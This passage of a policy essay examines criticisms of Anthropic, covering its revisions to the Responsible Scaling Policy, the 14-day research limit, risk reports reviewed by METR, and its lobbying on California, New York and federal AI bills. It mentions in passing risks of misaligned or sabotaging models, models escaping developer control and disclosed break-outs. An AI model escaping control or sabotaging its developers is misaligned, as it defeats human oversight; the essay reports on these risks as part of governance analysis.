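Amodei disputes the signatories' account of what Anthropic is doing. He says the "race to the top" means setting a good example that puts pressure on other companies, not hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

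Amodei's account of how Anthropic tries to influence its rivals does not settle how fast Anthropic itself builds. On that question, he mostly points to what the company has given up. It delayed the release of Mythos, and it refuses to sell to companies based in China. He says that at many points Anthropic has sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions involved sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

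Delaying the release of a dangerous model costs the company money and keeps the model away from criminals. It does much less to slow recursive self-improvement, because the company's own researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. To answer this charge, Anthropic would need to show that it had limited its own use of its best models, and until November it had little evidence of this.

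That month Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this limit an experiment and a "first small step." He also wants legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was almost speechless. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. If a runaway takes six more generations of Claude, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

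Even that overstates the delay, because the researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 30% faster, two weeks without it sets them back by a little over three days, and six such waits would set them back by less than three weeks in total. The setback grows if each model is a bigger improvement on the last, but it stays under 14 days per wait as long as the old model is still of any use.

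The rule may have benefits beyond the few days of delay. It applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use the new model from the start and have two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour before their colleagues use it to develop its successor. It also gives the company a procedure for holding a model back, and extending 14 days to 60 is easier than inventing the rule in an emergency. However, three days per model is very little if it reflects how much Anthropic will slow down when its rivals don't.

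## The charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges

In 2023, Anthropic made a much bigger promise than its 14-day limit. It said it would stop training new models whenever its safeguards were not adequate for their abilities. CAIS says Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and the signatories say the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone can compare them.

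### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how much harm they could do. A model at ASL-2 might provide some information about making a biological weapon, but too little or too unreliably to be of much use. A model at ASL-3 would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, meaning deaths on the scale of thousands or damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model also counted as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

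The promises had an if-then form. If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 protections. Security had to be strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and a hostile state could do so only at great expense. Before release, leading experts had to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or hold back the release until they were.

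A test at the end of training could come too late, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model every three months and whenever the model's "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

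Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it said, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, also said the pledge meant that if Anthropic's tools outgrew its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

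### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic issued a second version in October 2024. This version required it to test models every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had made teams rush. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, saying nobody could yet measure it with confidence. If a model showed signs that it could copy itself, Anthropic now had to test it further, but stricter safeguards were no longer automatic. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, which the first version had mentioned only as a guess about the future.

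In the log on its website, Anthropic admitted to four lapses during the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and few companies would have volunteered them. But Anthropic then relaxed two of the rules it had broken, the testing interval and the margin.

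A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mattered more than any of this. The exception no longer requires a rogue state to be involved. If any other developer is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

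In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, trace this wider exception to the second version and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. CAIS is right that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but the exception had already allowed the company to set that commitment aside.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. On 31 March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model at ASL-3. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that its protections no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections later that month.

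Anthropic had a decent reason for the second change. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to trick a public chatbot than to recruit one of the few employees able to steal the model. But Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, so it could expect people to be suspicious.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It has revised the text four times since, most recently on 8 July. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

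| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording since July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" (2023) | "would strongly consider pausing"; a duty to delay in two situations only | Weaker |
| Release | No release of an ASL-3 model while expert attacks on it still turn up any "risk of catastrophe" (2023) | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections"; for more dangerous models, mostly plans and published risk assessments | Same for now, weaker for later models |
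| Security against hostile states | "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" for models that dramatically speed up AI progress (2025) | "roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
| Preparing for a pause | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" (2023) | Nothing equivalent | Weaker |
| Public reporting | "Publicly share evaluation results after model deployment where possible" (2023) | "a Risk Report every 3-6 months", covering some unreleased models too | Stronger |
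| Outside review | "solicit input from external experts" (2025) | A full public review of any heavily redacted report on the most capable models; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can order others | Stronger |
| Changing the policy | The board approves, after consulting the Trust | The same | None |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SL4 is the second-highest of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe it as protection against theft by states.

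Anthropic weakened its promises about models more dangerous than those it was selling in February, but it did not remove any protection it already had. Some of the promises it dropped had little content, because Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. It now asks developers to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, which is also vague, so that part of the change is mostly in form.

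### A model that arrives before its safeguards

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that would double the pace of AI progress, and its security can keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. That service could steal the model and use it to speed up its own country's AI programme.

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model like this would belong at ASL-4. Under the rules of that year, it would have had to go through these steps:

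1. When a test sounded the alarm, Anthropic paused training and checked whether the test had been too cautious.
2. If it was a false alarm, the company wrote better tests, updated the policy with the board's approval and carried on.
3. If the model really was close to the danger line, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined ASL-4 and put the required security in place.
4. If the model had already crossed the line, Anthropic locked down the weights at once, and its leaders met to decide whether to delete them.

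What rivals were doing made no difference, short of an extreme emergency. By 2025 Anthropic had given itself more flexibility. When a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed too, it would still have to withdraw the model from sale or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

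Under the current text, Anthropic's duty depends on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
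- In any other situation it has no duty to delay. It must carry out certain security projects, keep records of all critical AI development work and publish its assessment of the risk. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve.

The third situation is the most likely. It covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. Anthropic made explicit in April that it can still decide to stop, but any company can do that.

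The example is close to real events. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. In the amended version of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. OpenAI was publicly aiming for an automated researcher by 2028, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would reach it soon.

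### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Whether a company should stop alone is a larger ethical question. As a reason for rewriting the policy in February, the argument was precautionary, because Anthropic admits in the new text that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

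In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons based on two and a half years of using the policy. It wrote that the thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

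Security was another problem, because RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards once models reached the higher ASLs, but the US government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

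Williams and Freund describe one more reason, which may be the best. A company that has to stop work when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong motive not to declare it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that ruling it out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold.

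If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own, but it would not have had to pause. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway. But under the old policy, whether Anthropic needed security that could keep out hostile states would have depended on a similarly subjective judgement at the next threshold.

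Anthropic's later behaviour gives this argument some support. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, it said it had met that next threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. It might have been slower to say so if doing so had obliged it to stop. But Anthropic made the declaration easier by reducing its consequences, and the old policy was valuable because crossing a threshold had consequences.

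Anthropic offers openness in place of the pause. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it grades itself on. It also publishes risk reports and must let outsiders review them in some cases. Amodei defended this approach in September, when he promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and argued that nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. That argument also applies to the old pause commitment, since outsiders had no good way of knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold for a pause. But outside reviewers who find a problem can't stop the company from going ahead.

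### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July. According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in important roles from "very low" to "low". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

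Anthropic also admitted in the report that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do.

The gap must have opened in 2025, while the old policy was still in force, so that policy's firmer wording did not prevent it. The public learned about it from the new reports. This is the best evidence in favour of the February rewrite, though a company can promise both to publish its mistakes and to stop when its safeguards fall behind.

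Mowshowitz doubted that the reports would be worth much but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that the company revealed a lot it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming". He adds that his fairly positive view assumes Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

Anthropic's public report did leave out something important about the speed of AI research. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more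 than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's threshold is 2. The public version of the report understated how close the company was to that threshold. Readers would have thought Anthropic was clearly below it, when its own staff thought it might be above. The report did not hide a danger that METR considered large, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low.

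Anthropic had also just moved the line. In the February version, Anthropic would cross it by making two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Since 8 July, progress has had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to the research. The new line is harder to cross because the fastest pace is higher than the average.

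Anthropic's July wording also settled a difficult case, in which progress would have slowed by half without AI but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace, but the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway progress, and steady progress isn't that. But METR's review covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the company changed the definition they would be judged by.

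### How independent the reviews are

Outside review worked in August in that METR found the problem, but METR did not publish its findings until 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out. When a review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. This one was voluntary, because a review is compulsory only if the public report is heavily redacted and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. METR doubted Anthropic's conclusion about that threshold. If Anthropic had wrongly decided it was below the threshold and invited no reviewers, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.

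Anthropic's staff are meant to be another check, since those who read the full report can object if the public version misleads. Until July, the company had to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It must now show it to at least 200 people, out of a workforce of more than 5,000. The rest get a lightly edited version. The company said it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

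In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and again expected the public text to change. Anthropic therefore had months of warning that its case on automated research was the weakest part of its reports.

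The terms of these reviews vary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. For compulsory reviews, the policy restricts reviewers only from publishing confidential information. Even that can be a serious limit. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its companion study of how fast Anthropic was moving.

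The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic must allow a full outside review if it heavily redacts that report and concludes that a model covered in it has crossed the threshold. Its November declaration was based on future models, so it could still argue that none of its existing models has crossed the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

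Anthropic kept its word in a narrow sense. It had always reserved the right to change the policy with the board's approval, and nobody has shown that it trained a model when the old text required it to stop. But a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when the company has strong reasons to continue. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be "incremental", and it later removed the central promise before it had ever stopped a training run because of it.

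Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly, and dropping it openly was the best option. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was binding when the footnote made it conditional.

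Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have made Anthropic fall behind, so competition can't explain why it left them out. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy its weaker pledges but not its new reports. If they do, Anthropic's example will have lowered safety standards at those companies, the opposite of a race to the top.

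Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic neglects present-day harms applies to every version of the policy. Anthropic says in the policy that other documents, such as its rules for users, cover those harms. In February it also narrowed the policy's list of catastrophes, removing nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyberattacks, without giving a reason in the policy.

Anthropic's decision to remove cyberattacks from its policy looks worse in hindsight. Five months later it disclosed break-outs by its own models, and by September Amodei was warning of much larger attacks by AI agents. The current policy covers AI that attacks on its own initiative, under misalignment, but has no threshold for AI that helps human hackers.

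### How quietly Anthropic did it

| Change | How Anthropic disclosed it | Quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: wider exception for careless rivals | In a footnote; the changelog's list of notable changes omits it | Yes |
| March 2025: no more promise to define ASL-4 tests early | In the changelog at the back of the policy; the website's log omits it and calls the update minor | Mostly |
| May 2025: weaker protection against insiders | In the changelog and on the website, as a minor revision | Partly |
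| February 2026: no more commitment to pause | In a public announcement and press interviews | No |
| July 2026: new definition of the research threshold | In the changelog, with a long explanation | No |

The February change was very public. Kaplan discussed it with TIME, and Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in a long post that the move away from pausing was the biggest change. He described the old commitments as "implied", which understates them, since Anthropic had written "We commit to pause training" in 2023.

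The company's own announcement was less candid. It runs to well over a thousand words and never uses the word "pause". It describes the old policy as a promise to introduce stricter safeguards when models became more capable, and leaves out the promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. The website's log entry for that day mentions the new roadmaps and risk reports but not what they replaced. Anthropic provides a marked-up copy showing every change for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a short, readable list of the commitments it dropped.

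"Quietly" describes the changes of 2024 and 2025 much better than the February change. Few readers would have noticed the footnote that made the pause conditional, and Anthropic left it off its list of notable changes. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the argument of an earlier critic, who accused the company of quietly weakening the policy "over time". That is more accurate than applying the word to February alone, the only change CAIS mentions in its press release.

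## The charge that Anthropic lobbied for self-serving regulation

The MisAnthropic Statement calls the regulation Anthropic has lobbied for "self-serving", and Combs reported critics' complaint that the company had retreated on its promises about regulation. A law would bind both Anthropic and its rivals, and Anthropic could not rewrite it with only its board's agreement, as it can its own safety policy.

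### Two opposite complaints

When safety advocates such as CAIS make this charge, they mean that Anthropic makes safety laws too weak, while David Sacks and many accelerationists mean that it frightens politicians into passing rules only a rich company can afford to follow.

To prove the first complaint, a critic needs to show that Anthropic asked for lighter duties than a bill already contained, or promoted a bill weaker than one with a real chance of passing. A weak law is not enough evidence, because other companies' lobbying may have weakened it. The critic also has to consider whether Anthropic asked for a change because the bill would have failed without it.

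The strength of Sacks's second complaint depends largely on which companies a safety law exempts. A law that cost every AI developer $5 million a year in testing and paperwork would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up bringing in $20 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's, which was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and the smallest company covered would pay 1% of its revenue.

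Both complaints can be true of the same company. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy and tests its models, so a law that makes everyone do so costs it very little, while a law that lets an official stop a release could cost it billions. A purely selfish Anthropic would support the first law and resist the second, drawing complaints from both camps. A sincere company that distrusted officials might do the same, which makes Anthropic's motives hard to judge.

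### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and guard against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Early versions would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let California's attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred.

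The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's sister organisation, was one of the bill's sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps write and promote a bill. The organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement therefore had first-hand experience of Anthropic's lobbying, and perhaps an old grievance about it. Nathan Calvin, who later criticised Anthropic's federal bill for Encode AI, worked for the Action Fund at the time.

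Anthropic wrote to the legislature on 23 July 2024 that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if lawmakers made substantial changes. It wanted them to drop a proposed new agency, drop a rule that cloud companies check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power, and narrow the protections for whistleblowers. Most importantly, it wanted the state to punish companies mainly for catastrophes they caused and much less for poor precautions beforehand. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

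Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to make advanced AI safe, so detailed rules might require the wrong things, while companies that feared being sued would have a reason to find out what worked. This is a respectable argument for ordinary accidents. It is much weaker for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, because nobody would be suing if AI killed most of humanity, and even in a smaller disaster, a company worth $20 billion that did $200 billion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it.

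In August lawmakers removed the agency and limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but they did not accept everything Anthropic had asked for. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

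CAIS can prove this accusation from Anthropic's own letter. The company asked for a weaker bill, got much of what it wanted, and then offered only lukewarm support. Anthropic can fairly answer that the changes may have helped the bill pass the legislature, and that Amodei's letter was still friendlier than anything Newsom heard from OpenAI or Google. The episode fits Sacks's theory badly, because a company hoping to capture its regulator would probably have welcomed a small specialist agency, and Anthropic asked California not to create one.

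### SB 53 and the argument over who weakened it

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a bill mainly about transparency. Newsom had convened experts who recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener based the bill's new duties on their advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Large developers must now publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and they may not punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law does not give any official the power to block a model.

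Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from California's AI safety bill shortly before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also reduced the number of workers who qualify for whistleblower protection.

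Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before it passed. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that the company had "argued for a stronger version of SB53 than was ultimately passed" and was "not the limiting factor".

In its public endorsement, Anthropic said that the law's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to disclose more about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Anthropic was asking for a stronger law, but the text was almost final by then. Without the drafts and emails from earlier in the year, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fought to keep the audits. Winshell blames the industry, which includes several companies that opposed the bill outright, so the removal of the audits is poor evidence against Anthropic in particular.

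### Sacks's attack

Amodei also told Calvin that supporting SB 53 had been "politically perilous", and there is good evidence for that. In October 2025 Jack Clark published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said companies should be open about what they were building. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts that he later said Anthropic wanted to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states like California.

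The dispute was partly about a provision in President Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei replied that the company preferred a single federal standard but objected to blocking the states without offering one.

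He gave two answers to the charge about start-ups. The first was that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them, so harming them, he wrote, "makes no sense for us". That answer is only half convincing, because most of those customers build products on Claude. A start-up that trains its own model competes with Anthropic, which might well gain if the start-up failed.

His other answer is much better. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. A company trying to burden small rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask California to exempt them. The companies that must comply are mostly Anthropic's largest competitors, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can afford the legal costs.

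Sacks could still say that state laws discourage investors long before a start-up reaches $500 million in revenue, or that lawmakers will lower the threshold once the principle is established. Both are possible, but they are predictions about later laws. 404 Media thought the accusation had some merit but sounded odd coming from Sacks and Musk, who had gained more direct influence over AI policy by working for the president.

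In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic advocates regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Anthropic lost goodwill in Washington over SB 53. But the law probably added little expense or restriction, since Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy of the kind it requires.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was tougher than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

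Anthropic took no official position that month, but Clark criticised the bill on X. He thought it was too broad and worried that companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two authors, replied that the criticism was wrong because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

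Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic welcomed the result.

Clark's comments support the safety advocates a little, because they helped the bill's opponents and defended small companies that the bill would not have affected. But several companies and trade groups were lobbying Hochul, and one co-founder's posts don't show that Anthropic caused any particular change. This bill doesn't support Sacks either, since Clark was complaining that it might be too hard on small developers.

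### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than transparency. Amodei wrote in an essay that month that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". He wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company published a framework for federal law alongside the essay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wrote that preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, "is powerful, so it should be surgical".

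On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. He cautioned that the text does not contain the word "Anthropic". Anthropic soon settled the question of who wrote it when Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team, wrote on X that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language.

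Parts of the draft go further than California's law, SB 53. The draft covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. It would also require the largest developers to let outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

Those evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standard. The developer would choose and pay them, though the fee couldn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency.

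Blocking a dangerous model would be slow and difficult. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon:

1. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case. No other agency or official could suspend the model under the draft.
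3. Commerce would have to show that the risk was imminent and above the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.
4. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

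Calvin pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He called himself "viscerally angry" about the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft's list of dangers is also short, covering only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. A model that obediently helped its developer double the speed of AI research would not seem to qualify, although Anthropic regards that as one of the most dangerous things a model could do. Other provisions of the draft do deal with automated research.

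It would also preempt state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, including the relevant parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. Anthropic would have replaced SB 53, the California law it had endorsed a year earlier. That fits its long-standing preference for one national standard, but replacing the state law made the strength of the federal one much more important.

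### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. It did not give safety advocates everything they wanted. The sponsors' June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

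Anthropic's draft was even weaker in several ways. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators and makes a dangerous model easier to block. The two bills override much the same state safety laws, but only Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's bill would probably make such a model harder to stop than it is now.

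Hashim's other complaint was that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, and states could no longer fill the gap. Clark had recently said he thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, which left little time for a Congress that had not yet passed an AI safety law. Anthropic had also said in 2025 that regulators should be able to update the rules in SB 53.

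Hashim did think Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape, and automated AI research. A legislator could have taken those sections and ignored the rest.

### Anthropic's defence of the draft

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's reply at length. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on slowing down were too new to turn into law. He said he had taken the damage threshold directly from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and make rules about a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that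 didn't limit regulation somewhere.

Cimino wrote that the power to block a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He compared the draft to workplace safety law, under which officials can ask a court to stop an urgent danger. Mowshowitz answered that this works for ordinary hazards, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

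Anthropic has reason to fear a vindictive government after its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Mowshowitz says officials had also already acted against its Fable 5 model, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. A court would protect OpenAI or a small start-up from the same treatment, so the safeguard isn't purely self-serving. But Anthropic could have protected itself by asking for a quick appeal after a block, and it chose instead to put the whole burden on the government before a block.

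The excuse that this was only a compromise is not very persuasive. Negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect, and any concessions to the rest of the industry would come on top of those Anthropic had already made. If the company known for safety opens with a weaker bill than one already introduced by two members of Congress from opposing parties, others will find it harder to demand a stronger one. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

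### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

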